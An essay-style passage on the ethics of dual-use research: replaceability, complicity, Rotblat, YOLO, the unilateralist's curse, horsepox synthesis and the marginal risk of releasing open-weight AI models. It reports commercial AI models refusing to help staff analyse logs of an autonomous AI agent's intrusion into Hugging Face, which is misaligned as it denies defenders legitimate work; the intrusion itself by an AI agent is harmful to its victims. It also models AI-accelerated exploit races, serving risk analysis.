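Consequentialists can simply accept the conclusion. If the rival's zeal would lead to a weapon that kills thousands, those people have more at stake than George does, and his refusal may look like a concern for his own moral purity. Consequentialists can also reply that they need not calculate before every decision, as the philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). People with firm commitments may do more good over their lives than people who reconsider everything, even if those commitments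 occasionally lead to a worse result. A chemist who refuses all weapons work is also harder to persuade with a convenient story about his rival.

The example also leaves out much of the uncertainty George would face in real life. Suppose he would do ten months' worth of research a year and his rival twelve. If the post would otherwise stay empty, accepting it slows the research on average only if there is more than an 83% chance that the rival would take it. The rival might also move to another weapons laboratory if George accepts, in which case George would add a chemist to the field without removing the rival.

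Even with these refinements, the reasoning would permit someone to become a guard in a brutal prison camp as long as the next applicant was crueller, and could even require it. Some consequentialists accept this if the guard really would spare prisoners. Others take it as a sign that participation itself matters, apart from the difference a person makes.

### Complicity

Christopher Kutz developed this idea in *Complicity* (2000). He argued that a person who intentionally takes part in a joint project is accountable for what the participants do together, even if that person made no difference to the resulting harm. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. No single airman made much difference to the firestorm, but Kutz thought each was accountable for it.

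If George joined the laboratory, he would therefore share accountability for its weapons, even if his rival would have done the same work. This explains why "someone else would have done it" often sounds like a poor excuse. But George might still be right to accept the job if he could prevent a much worse programme, and Kutz's principle provides no way to weigh that benefit against his accountability for the weapons.

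It is also unclear who counts as a participant. A chemist who designs a weapon clearly takes part in making it, but people may disagree about the laboratory's cleaner or the company that supplies its glassware. Matuschak wondered whether using AI models in his designs would make him "party to something essentially noxious". He had no part in training the models, so his connection to any harm they cause is less direct than George's would be to the weapons. He eventually decided that an experimental reading tool was acceptable for now, but ruled out systems that were likely to displace jobs directly or that someone could turn into weapons.

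We don't need a theory of complicity to see that the scientist who posted the virus recipe is responsible. She may have acted alone, and people would use the recipe she posted. The existence of a rival affects how much good she would have done by keeping it secret, but she would still be the person who published it.

### Joseph Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat had the idea of an atomic bomb in February 1939. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalled trying to put it out of his mind because he did not think scientists should work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that others, especially in Germany, might not have the same scruples. He joined the work partly because of the argument that someone else would build the bomb, and by early 1944 he was at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it.

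In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat described what changed his mind. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Nothing suggests that his departure delayed the test or the bombings. By the time he left, the project employed more than 100,000 people and had the full support of the American government. Even if he had caused a delay, it would be hard to say whether the delay did good or harm, because historians still disagree about whether the bombs shortened the war.

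His case shows that one scientist could be easy to replace late in a large, well-funded project. It is much weaker evidence about what a group of physicists could have done by refusing several years earlier, when few people understood the problem. It also does not show how much his example might have influenced his colleagues, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

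Rotblat later gave several reasons why others had stayed. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was no longer a threat, but feared leaving would harm their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts. In *Retrospective*, Holdren described him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

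Rotblat's case also shows that people can believe for a long time, without good evidence, that others will build a technology anyway. He had joined the American bomb project to prevent a German monopoly, but wartime secrecy kept him from knowing how far the Germans had got. By the time he learned that they had given up, he had already contributed to the bomb.

After leaving the Manhattan Project, Joseph Rotblat spent the rest of his academic career on medical uses of nuclear physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss nuclear weapons and disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. An assessment of his decision to leave should include any good this work did, even if his departure had no effect on the bomb.

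### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in images quickly enough to work on live video. It became one of the most widely used tools in computer vision. Redmon had been uneasy about its uses for some time. The 2018 paper on YOLO's third version, quoted by Clark (2018) in *ImportAI 88*, included sarcastic remarks about companies harvesting personal data and about military funding for vision research.

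On 20 February 2020, Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped his computer-vision research because its military uses and threats to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". He was discussing whether authors should have to describe the social effects of their research. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), one person replying to him suggested that he could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness instead of leaving.

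About two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues in Taiwan published a fourth version that was about 10% more accurate and 12% faster than the third (Clark, 2020, *Import AI 196*). When asked for his opinion, Redmon replied, "doesn't matter what I think!" By June, another developer had released a further version (Clark, 2020, *Import AI 201*).

Clark took the fourth version as a sign that some kinds of technical progress are inevitable. It does show that the software could improve without its creator. The new version appeared two months after Redmon's announcement, but the delay he caused could be anything from nothing to well over a year. Bochkovskiy and his colleagues had probably begun their work before the announcement. The fourth version also came about two years after the third, and nobody knows whether Redmon would have published one sooner if he had kept going.

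Redmon was also easy to replace by then because he had already released YOLO as well-documented open-source code, which other people could build on without asking him. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if he had kept the original program to himself in 2016. Other teams were working on object detection, and Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) compared the new version with a rival system, EfficientDet. Something similar would probably have appeared, but perhaps later or in a form that was harder to use.

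Unlike Rotblat, Redmon could explain his decision publicly, and it started a debate among researchers. He told them that nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers considered its risks. New versions of YOLO soon appeared, but this does not refute his claim, because only one prominent researcher had stopped.

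## The unilateralist's curse

In the earlier example, each of the ten laboratories had a 5% chance of releasing its model, whatever its reasons. Suppose instead that all ten directors want only what is best for the world, and that each would release the model only if they thought it would probably do more good than harm. Nine decide that it is too dangerous, but the tenth honestly disagrees and posts the weights online.

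Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the group tends to act too often, because its most optimistic member decides. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. In another, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

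### The model

Let *V*\* be the true value of a project to everyone, which is positive if the project does good and negative if it does harm. Each of the *N* actors forms an estimate, *V*\* + *d*, where *d* is an error independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is at most *x*.

Suppose the project is harmful. An actor holds back if *V*\* + *d* is zero or less, which means that *d* is no greater than −*V*\*. The probability of this is *F*(−*V*\*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* actors hold back is *F*(−*V*\*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

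*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If *V*\* is −1, the harm is as large as a typical error. A single actor then mistakenly goes ahead 15.9% of the time, but the chance that at least one actor does so is 49.9% with four actors and 57.8% with five.

| Number of actors | *V*\* = −0.5 | *V*\* = −1 | *V*\* = −2 |
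|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

When *V*\* is about −1.64, each laboratory has the earlier 5% chance of release, and the chance of at least one release among ten laboratories is again 40.1%.

In this model, no actor is selfish, and each is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. Adding actors makes it more likely that at least one will make an error large enough to mistake a harmful project for a good one, even though no individual's judgement gets worse.

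Wrongly holding back is much less of a problem for a group. If *V*\* is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but five actors all do so only about once in 10,000 times. The group therefore carries out nearly every good project and too many bad ones. The problem is milder when someone can undo the action, although the group may still waste effort reversing mistakes, and some harm may occur before anyone notices.

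### Auctions and vetoes

The model resembles a problem in auctions called the winner's curse. Suppose five people bid for a jar of coins worth $100, and each guesses its value with a typical error of $10. The guesses are right on average, but the highest will typically be about $12 too high. With ten bidders, it will be about $15 too high. The person with the highest guess usually wins, so a winner who bids their full guess will tend to overpay. In an auction the winner bears that loss, whereas an actor who goes ahead with a harmful project imposes the loss on everyone.

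As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate becomes less accurate. The benefit appears in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The curse arises because the decision depends on the highest estimate rather than on the average or a majority vote.

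The problem reverses when any one actor can block a project, because the most pessimistic judge then decides. If *V*\* is +1 and five actors must all agree, the chance that at least one of them blocks the project is 57.8%, the same as the chance that at least one of five would carry out a project with a value of −1. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may reflect honest disagreement about what would be best for everyone.

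The same reasoning applies to censorship. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* compares an author who publishes something others think harmful with a reviewer who can block a publication the other reviewers see no problem with. Giving every reviewer a veto would prevent some dangerous publications but also block many useful ones. A vote among the reviewers avoids both problems. A veto does less damage when people can get around it, as when a group of states acts without the Security Council's approval.

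### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people trying to serve the common good in these situations. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to act or veto alone, by enough to remove the group's tendency to do so too often. People can follow the principle in three ways.

The actors can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. If five actors averaged their estimates of a project with a value of −1, the average would be positive only 1.3% of the time. But they may not know who the others are, and people who have heard the same arguments can still disagree. The decision may also be about whether to share the information at all. If the scientists with the airborne HIV strain asked every virologist in the world whether to reveal it, they would reveal it by asking.

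An actor who cannot consult anyone can discount her estimate of a project's value. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, so she should ask what the project would be worth in that case. Suppose there are four actors, and her estimate is 0.8. If she treats very good and very bad projects as equally likely in advance, and her typical error is as large as the typical spread in their values, she should halve her estimate to 0.4, which still makes the project look worthwhile. But if the other three are holding back because their estimates are negative, the expected value falls to about −0.45, and she should hold back too.

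In practice the others will also discount their estimates, so their silence is weaker evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for everyone to use. They assumed that projects' true values and the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that all the actors know this and use the same threshold. Two actors should then act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above about 1. With a threshold of 1, the chance that any of the four carries out a project with a value of −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. A project with a value of +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time.

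These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, they should be higher if most of the projects people consider are harmful. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually calculate them, partly because the value of a real project is rarely a single number.

The remaining way is for each actor to keep her own opinion but defer to a group procedure on whether to act, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any procedure that takes the choice away from the most optimistic actor will help. Even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the bias, though groups are unlikely to adopt that rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws or customs that discourage acting alone, or holding a majority vote and accepting the result. If a vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and act only if she thinks the majority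 would agree.

Scientists have sometimes decided together how to handle risky research. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for the research. In the early 2000s, after two studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could misuse.

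The methods differ in how often they stop a bad project and how often they allow a good one. The chances below are for five actors with the same distribution of errors.

| How the five actors decide | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
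| Each acts only on an estimate above about 1.1 | about 8% | about 95% |
| They take a majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as averaging, and needs less communication.

### Whether rational actors avoid the curse

The first row of the table describes actors who ignore what other people's silence implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal discussions often overlook this implication, and uses a result about jury voting to show what more careful actors would do.

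Suppose 15 researchers could each write a risky paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each researcher's private impression of it is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression wrote the paper, then a harmful paper would still be written 98.7% of the time. But a researcher who believed the others were following this rule would not follow it herself. Her choice matters only if none of the other 14 writes the paper, which under this rule means that all 14 have unfavourable impressions.

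If everybody always stayed silent, however, their silence would not be evidence about the paper, and a researcher with a favourable impression should write it. In the stable solution, each researcher with a favourable impression writes the paper about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, and a beneficial one fails to appear about 18% of the time. Adding more researchers barely changes these error rates, so the chance of a mistake no longer approaches certainty as the group grows.

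The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2012) had proved more generally, in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, that if identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all adopt is one that no single actor could improve on by changing strategy alone. He added that they might do better if they could take on different roles.

Careful reasoning helps but does not replace coordination. A majority vote among the 15 researchers would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. Evidence is also mixed on whether people reason this way. The same essay cites research in which firms bidding in American federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse. In jury experiments, individuals considered when their votes would matter, but the theory predicted the decisions of whole juries less well.

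### Useful mavericks

Many people we now admire acted against the judgement of their contemporaries. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this embarrassing for their argument.

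One of their replies is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Their example of a failure is the release of a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 by Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

They also argue that the curse may have done good in the past by counteracting an opposite bias. If scholars were once far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Or possibly acting alone was a bad bet that succeeded by luck, especially if many separate decisions all depended on whether science would turn out to be beneficial.

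If the good results were due to luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if they were due to an opposite bias, people should adopt it only where that bias has weakened. Bostrom and colleagues think the bias may have weakened in science, which now rewards originality.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this, arguing that a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress. Better ideas are already hard to find, and people tend to conform even without threats. Dissenters still risk prison in some places, and elsewhere they can face lawsuits or lose funding and promotions. The essay recommends arguing about a project's specific harms rather than requiring general conformity, and claims that people already understand the dangers in fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology.

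Some of its examples do not fit the model. They include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Both wanted different things from their opponents. Neither had overestimated the value of a project that their opponents had judged more accurately, so the model gives Tubman no reason to defer to slaveholders.

One reader of the essay raised another doubt about relying on history, replying that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies allow one person to do much more damage. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same. The model supports part of each view. A long run of useful mavericks is evidence about the average project, but it is little evidence about rare projects whose harm would outweigh many successes.

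### Who gets a vote

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone who could have leaked the papers, and followed its result, he would have kept them secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote need not be limited to those people. The American public also had a stake in the matter and might well have voted for disclosure. This reply defends the principle in Ellsberg's case but makes it less useful, because supporters and opponents of an action can each usually think of a wider group that would agree with them.

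Restricting the vote to people who can act can exclude those most opposed to acting. Suppose five other companies could have built the ten laboratories' model but never tried because they thought it too dangerous. A vote among the ten would leave them out. On the other hand, outsiders may not know enough to judge, and the actors may be unable to inform them without revealing the secret. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a country that intends to ignore the result should have a vote at all, but they leave these questions open.

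Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 version discussed a related objection that they dropped from the published article. Conformity helps members of a group to cooperate, and some groups are already too powerful. If each boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by withdrawing, the public is better off when each boss acts on his own judgment. The principle of conformity applies only to people who are trying to serve the common good, but as they recognised, the bosses may believe that they are. The objection is strongest when a small group makes decisions that mainly affect outsiders, as Ellsberg's colleagues did.

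### When people make the same mistake

In the model, the actors' errors are independent, but this is unlikely among experts in one field, just as independent decisions were unlikely among the ten laboratories. If five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one carries out a project worth −1 falls from 57.8% to about 41%. If all five make the same error, the chance is 15.9%, the same as for one actor.

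Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also weaken the remedies. With independent errors, a majority vote approves the project only 3.1% of the time. That rises to about 11% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 15.9% with identical errors. The vote is still better than letting anyone act alone, unless the errors are identical, in which case it makes no difference.

The number of people who agree can also be misleading. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% take their view from one religious teacher, while the other 10% follow many different teachers who have all led them to conclude that he is wrong. The majority's view is in effect a single opinion, so the minority may have better evidence. The reader advised forming opinions independently and acting on them collectively.

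If a whole field is too optimistic, even a single actor is likely to go ahead with a harmful project, and a vote will not stop it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this bias as separate from the curse. If the whole field is too pessimistic, the curse may help by offsetting the bias, although they expect such cases to be rare.

### Where existing institutions already help

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but thought society often manages the problem without anyone having to think about it. His example is a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Other researchers are screening molecules too, so the most optimistic one will probably put forward a bad candidate. This hardly matters, because later trials test for side effects. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but the economy benefits from people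 who are optimistic enough to start them.

Armstrong thought the curse mattered most in three situations. The first is a small chance of an enormous disaster, because institutions learn mainly from frequent events. He pointed to experiments that alter flu viruses, where the safety reviewers were often other researchers with similar priorities. The second is weak regulation, as when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The third is a new technology that has no rules yet. He thought future AI would combine all three.

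This is a more useful guide than a general rule of conformity because it focuses on what would happen after a mistake. The molecule has to pass many more tests before it can hurt anyone, but a laboratory that releases a model's weights may have no chance to correct its error.

### Error, self-interest or a difference in values

The curse explains an unwise act only if the actor shared the others' aims and misjudged the consequences. If he acted for money or fame, or cared about different things, asking him to discount his estimate would not address his reason for acting. Real cases usually involve both misjudgment and differing motives.

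Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. They believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a small elite control nuclear policy, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues present this as an example of the curse, though they say it may be too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake.

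The four governments' silence was only weak evidence that publication would harm the world, because each had a military reason to keep the secret whatever it thought about the common good. The magazine's staff also seem to have valued public control over nuclear policy more highly than the governments did. A difference in values therefore explains the decision to publish at least as well as an error does.

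#### Szilard, Joliot and Rotblat

In early 1939 physicists did not yet know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that the answer would help Germany build a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was working on the same question, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication.

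In March, Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and in April it reported that each fission releases several. Once Joliot had made clear that he would not stop publishing, Szilard and Fermi published their results too. Before the end of April, physicists in Germany had written to their government about the possible military and industrial uses of fission.

Szilard's plan fits the model in that it needed every capable group to cooperate, so one refusal was enough to defeat it. Other parts of the case fit less well. Joliot knew about Szilard's concerns before he published, so a failure to share information does not explain his decision. He may have thought a bomb too remote to worry about, which would be an error of the kind the model describes. But he also had an interest in publishing first, and his profession strongly valued open publication.

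Joliot may not have been the most optimistic judge. Most physicists at the time took openness for granted, and a vote among those working on fission might well have favoured publication. If so, Szilard was the outlier, and under the principle of conformity he should have accepted their decision. It is also hard to say whether publication did harm overall, since it encouraged research in Britain and the United States as well as in Germany.

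Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb later took him to Los Alamos, faced the same choice that year. He decided to tell nobody about his idea, but confided in colleagues after war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues overstate his role when they write that by doing so he triggered Britain's bomb project on his own. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two other physicists in Britain, sent the government their own analysis in 1940.

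Error explains Rotblat's conduct better than Joliot's, because Rotblat gained little by speaking. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

#### The synthesis of horsepox

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, rebuilt the virus from DNA fragments they ordered by post. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans first described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The danger was that someone could use the same method to make smallpox, which exists only in two secure laboratories.

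Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Experts disagreed about the value of the work. Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that its claimed benefits did not justify the risks, because publishing the method made smallpox easier to create. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall expected the technique to remain difficult even after publication, which would limit who could misuse it.

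Noyce and Evans (2018) defended their decision in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They said the work still required advanced training and insider knowledge, and that talented scientists could already find what they needed in earlier papers. They hoped horsepox might make a safer smallpox vaccine. They also claimed that "all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over centuries", a version of the argument from inevitability.

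A later history, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, says that researchers had considered it infeasible to build such large viruses from synthetic DNA, and that Noyce and Evans's paper provided a protocol that many molecular biologists could carry out. If this is right, they underestimated how much their paper would help other people. This disagreement also counts against the claim that everyone already understands the dangers in fields that need special caution.

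Self-interest played a part too. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the research and planned to develop the vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, reported that Tonix told investors it might profit by selling the vaccine or a priority review voucher. The American government would award Tonix the voucher if it licensed the vaccine, and another company could buy it. Koblentz also found the scientific case weak. The strain came from a horse in Mongolia in 1976 and was probably not an ancestor of the original smallpox vaccine. Newer vaccines already avoided the heart problems that Tonix hoped to prevent, and the United States had 24 million doses of one.

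The company's hope of profit helps explain why anyone attempted the synthesis. It is a weaker explanation for the decision to publish, since a company can develop a vaccine without publishing every step. The scientists may have overestimated the benefits or given more weight to medical progress than their critics did. In their own account, they cite possible treatments for cancer and malaria as reasons to develop such methods.

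They obtained approval from their institution, commissioned a legal review, told the World Health Organization about their plans and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. This looks much like following existing institutions, as the principle of conformity recommends. But a smallpox outbreak would threaten every country, and the Canadian agencies represented only Canada. Bostrom and colleagues had warned that when each country follows its own rules, the one that judges a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

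Journals can recreate the same problem. If three journals each had a 15.9% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 40.4%. The two journals that rejected the horsepox paper may have had reasons unrelated to its danger, so their decisions do not show that *PLOS ONE* was the most optimistic of the three. But if they did reject it because of the risk, they could not keep the method out of print, because the authors needed only one journal to accept the paper.

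## What one developer changes by withholding or releasing a model

A developer that withholds a dangerous model is in much the same position as the journals that rejected the horsepox paper, because someone else may publish an equivalent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can do little evaluation and freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release with open weights.

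Withholding a model may be worthwhile if it delays dangerous uses and people use the time to protect themselves. The length of the delay depends on who can get a substitute, meaning another tool with the same capability. An intelligence agency may find one within weeks, while a bored teenager may never look for one.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing tools already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, bases its framework for assessing open-weight models on this idea. Suppose 100 people could carry out a certain cyberattack without any AI model, existing open models raise the number to 130, and a new model would raise it to 135. The marginal risk of releasing the new model comes from the extra 5 people, even if all 135 would use it.

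Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who thinks an open model is dangerous to identify the threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then show how much risk the model adds (the marginal risk). They also ask how easily people could defend against that added risk, and what the assessment assumes. When they reviewed research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. Their review predates the cyber capabilities described below by two years.

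The framework can mislead when many developers apply it in turn. If five companies each release a model 5% more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but together they raise capability by 28%. The marginal risk of releasing a model is lower if people can already download a similar one. The possibility that a rival might publish one next year does not lower that risk yet, but it limits how long withholding can help.

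### Who can find a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines how long different groups would take to find a substitute if a developer withheld a model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and well-funded criminals, might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train their own model on the withheld model's outputs, or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders with few resources often have none of these options. Withholding could therefore delay these defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop.

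In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a random time. A group that is still looking is as likely to find one in the next week as it was in the first. If λ is the group's yearly rate of finding a substitute, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and its average wait is 1/λ years.

Let *q* be the amount of capability the model gives to a group that can use it. Without a release, the group has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of having the capability by time *t*. An immediate release raises that probability to 1. It therefore adds

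*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to the group's expected capability at time *t*.

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunists, who would misuse a model that was easy to get but would not search for a substitute, have a rate close to zero.

| Time after release | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
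|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | nearly *q* |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it brings more benefit to the group that would otherwise have waited longer. At these rates, that group is the defenders.

A case from July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Commey recounts, when staff sought help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. One incident can't show how often this happens, or whether the refusals did any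 lasting harm.

### Why a larger gain for defenders does not settle the matter

Commey does not conclude that the table favours release, though it might seem to. Opportunists gain the most from release, and there may be a great many of them. Suppose the three groups are equally important and the model is equally useful to each. After a year, release has added 0.50*q* for defenders and about 1.39*q* for the two groups of attackers combined. Release would then reduce harm only if each unit of capability prevented about 2.8 times as much harm when defenders use it as it caused when attackers use it.

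The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's illustrative values for *q* are 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more for attackers during the first seven months and more for defenders after that. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, the defenders' advantage disappears. With substitution rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders after a year.

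Nobody can recall published weights, and Commey counts this as a separate drawback of releasing them. The size of the drawback is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how likely the developer is to discover a serious danger after publication.

The model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. This simplification matters a great deal in practice because the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight model, which everyone can download on the same day. If both attackers and defenders get their substitute this way, withholding delays them equally. It also delays the opportunists, who do not have to search for a widely publicized model.

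### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. Commey calls the period in between a defender-first window. This window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute for the model and the public release occurs.

Let *m* be the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish, *a* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *w* the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish in time is

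*m* / (*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*w*)).

The fraction at the start is the chance that, with no deadline, the defenders would finish before the attackers found a substitute. The rest of the formula accounts for the deadline. Commey uses an illustrative value of 2.5 for *m*, which means defenders take about five months on average.

| Length of window | Attackers take 1.05 years on average | Attackers take 4 months on average |
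|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41.9% | 34.0% |
| 6 months | 59.6% | 42.5% |
| 1 year | 70.2% | 45.3% |
| No public release | 72.5% | 45.5% |

When attackers find substitutes quickly, a longer window hardly helps. Extending it from six months to a year raises the chance of success by less than three percentage points. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even an unlimited window gives only a one-in-nine chance of success. The developer would do more good by helping defenders work faster.

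Commey compared four policies, each of which also affects ordinary users and the amount of opportunistic misuse. With the illustrative values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best, slightly ahead of releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. Controlled access came third, and releasing the weights with minimal restrictions came last. Safeguards on released weights deter some casual misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them.

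Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. The calculation is more useful for showing when each policy does best. For example, controlled access does best when opportunists would do a lot of damage and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

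#### A race between exploits and fixes

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. An attacker has to find a software flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender has to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a fix. Users install the fix gradually over about nine weeks. Once the fix is public, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw.

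Each side attempts one step a week, and better AI models make each attempt more likely to succeed. Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates for five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview, both made by the American company Anthropic. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Adding up the times for each step for a single flaw gives the following averages.

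| Who has which model | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Defender's time to ship a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
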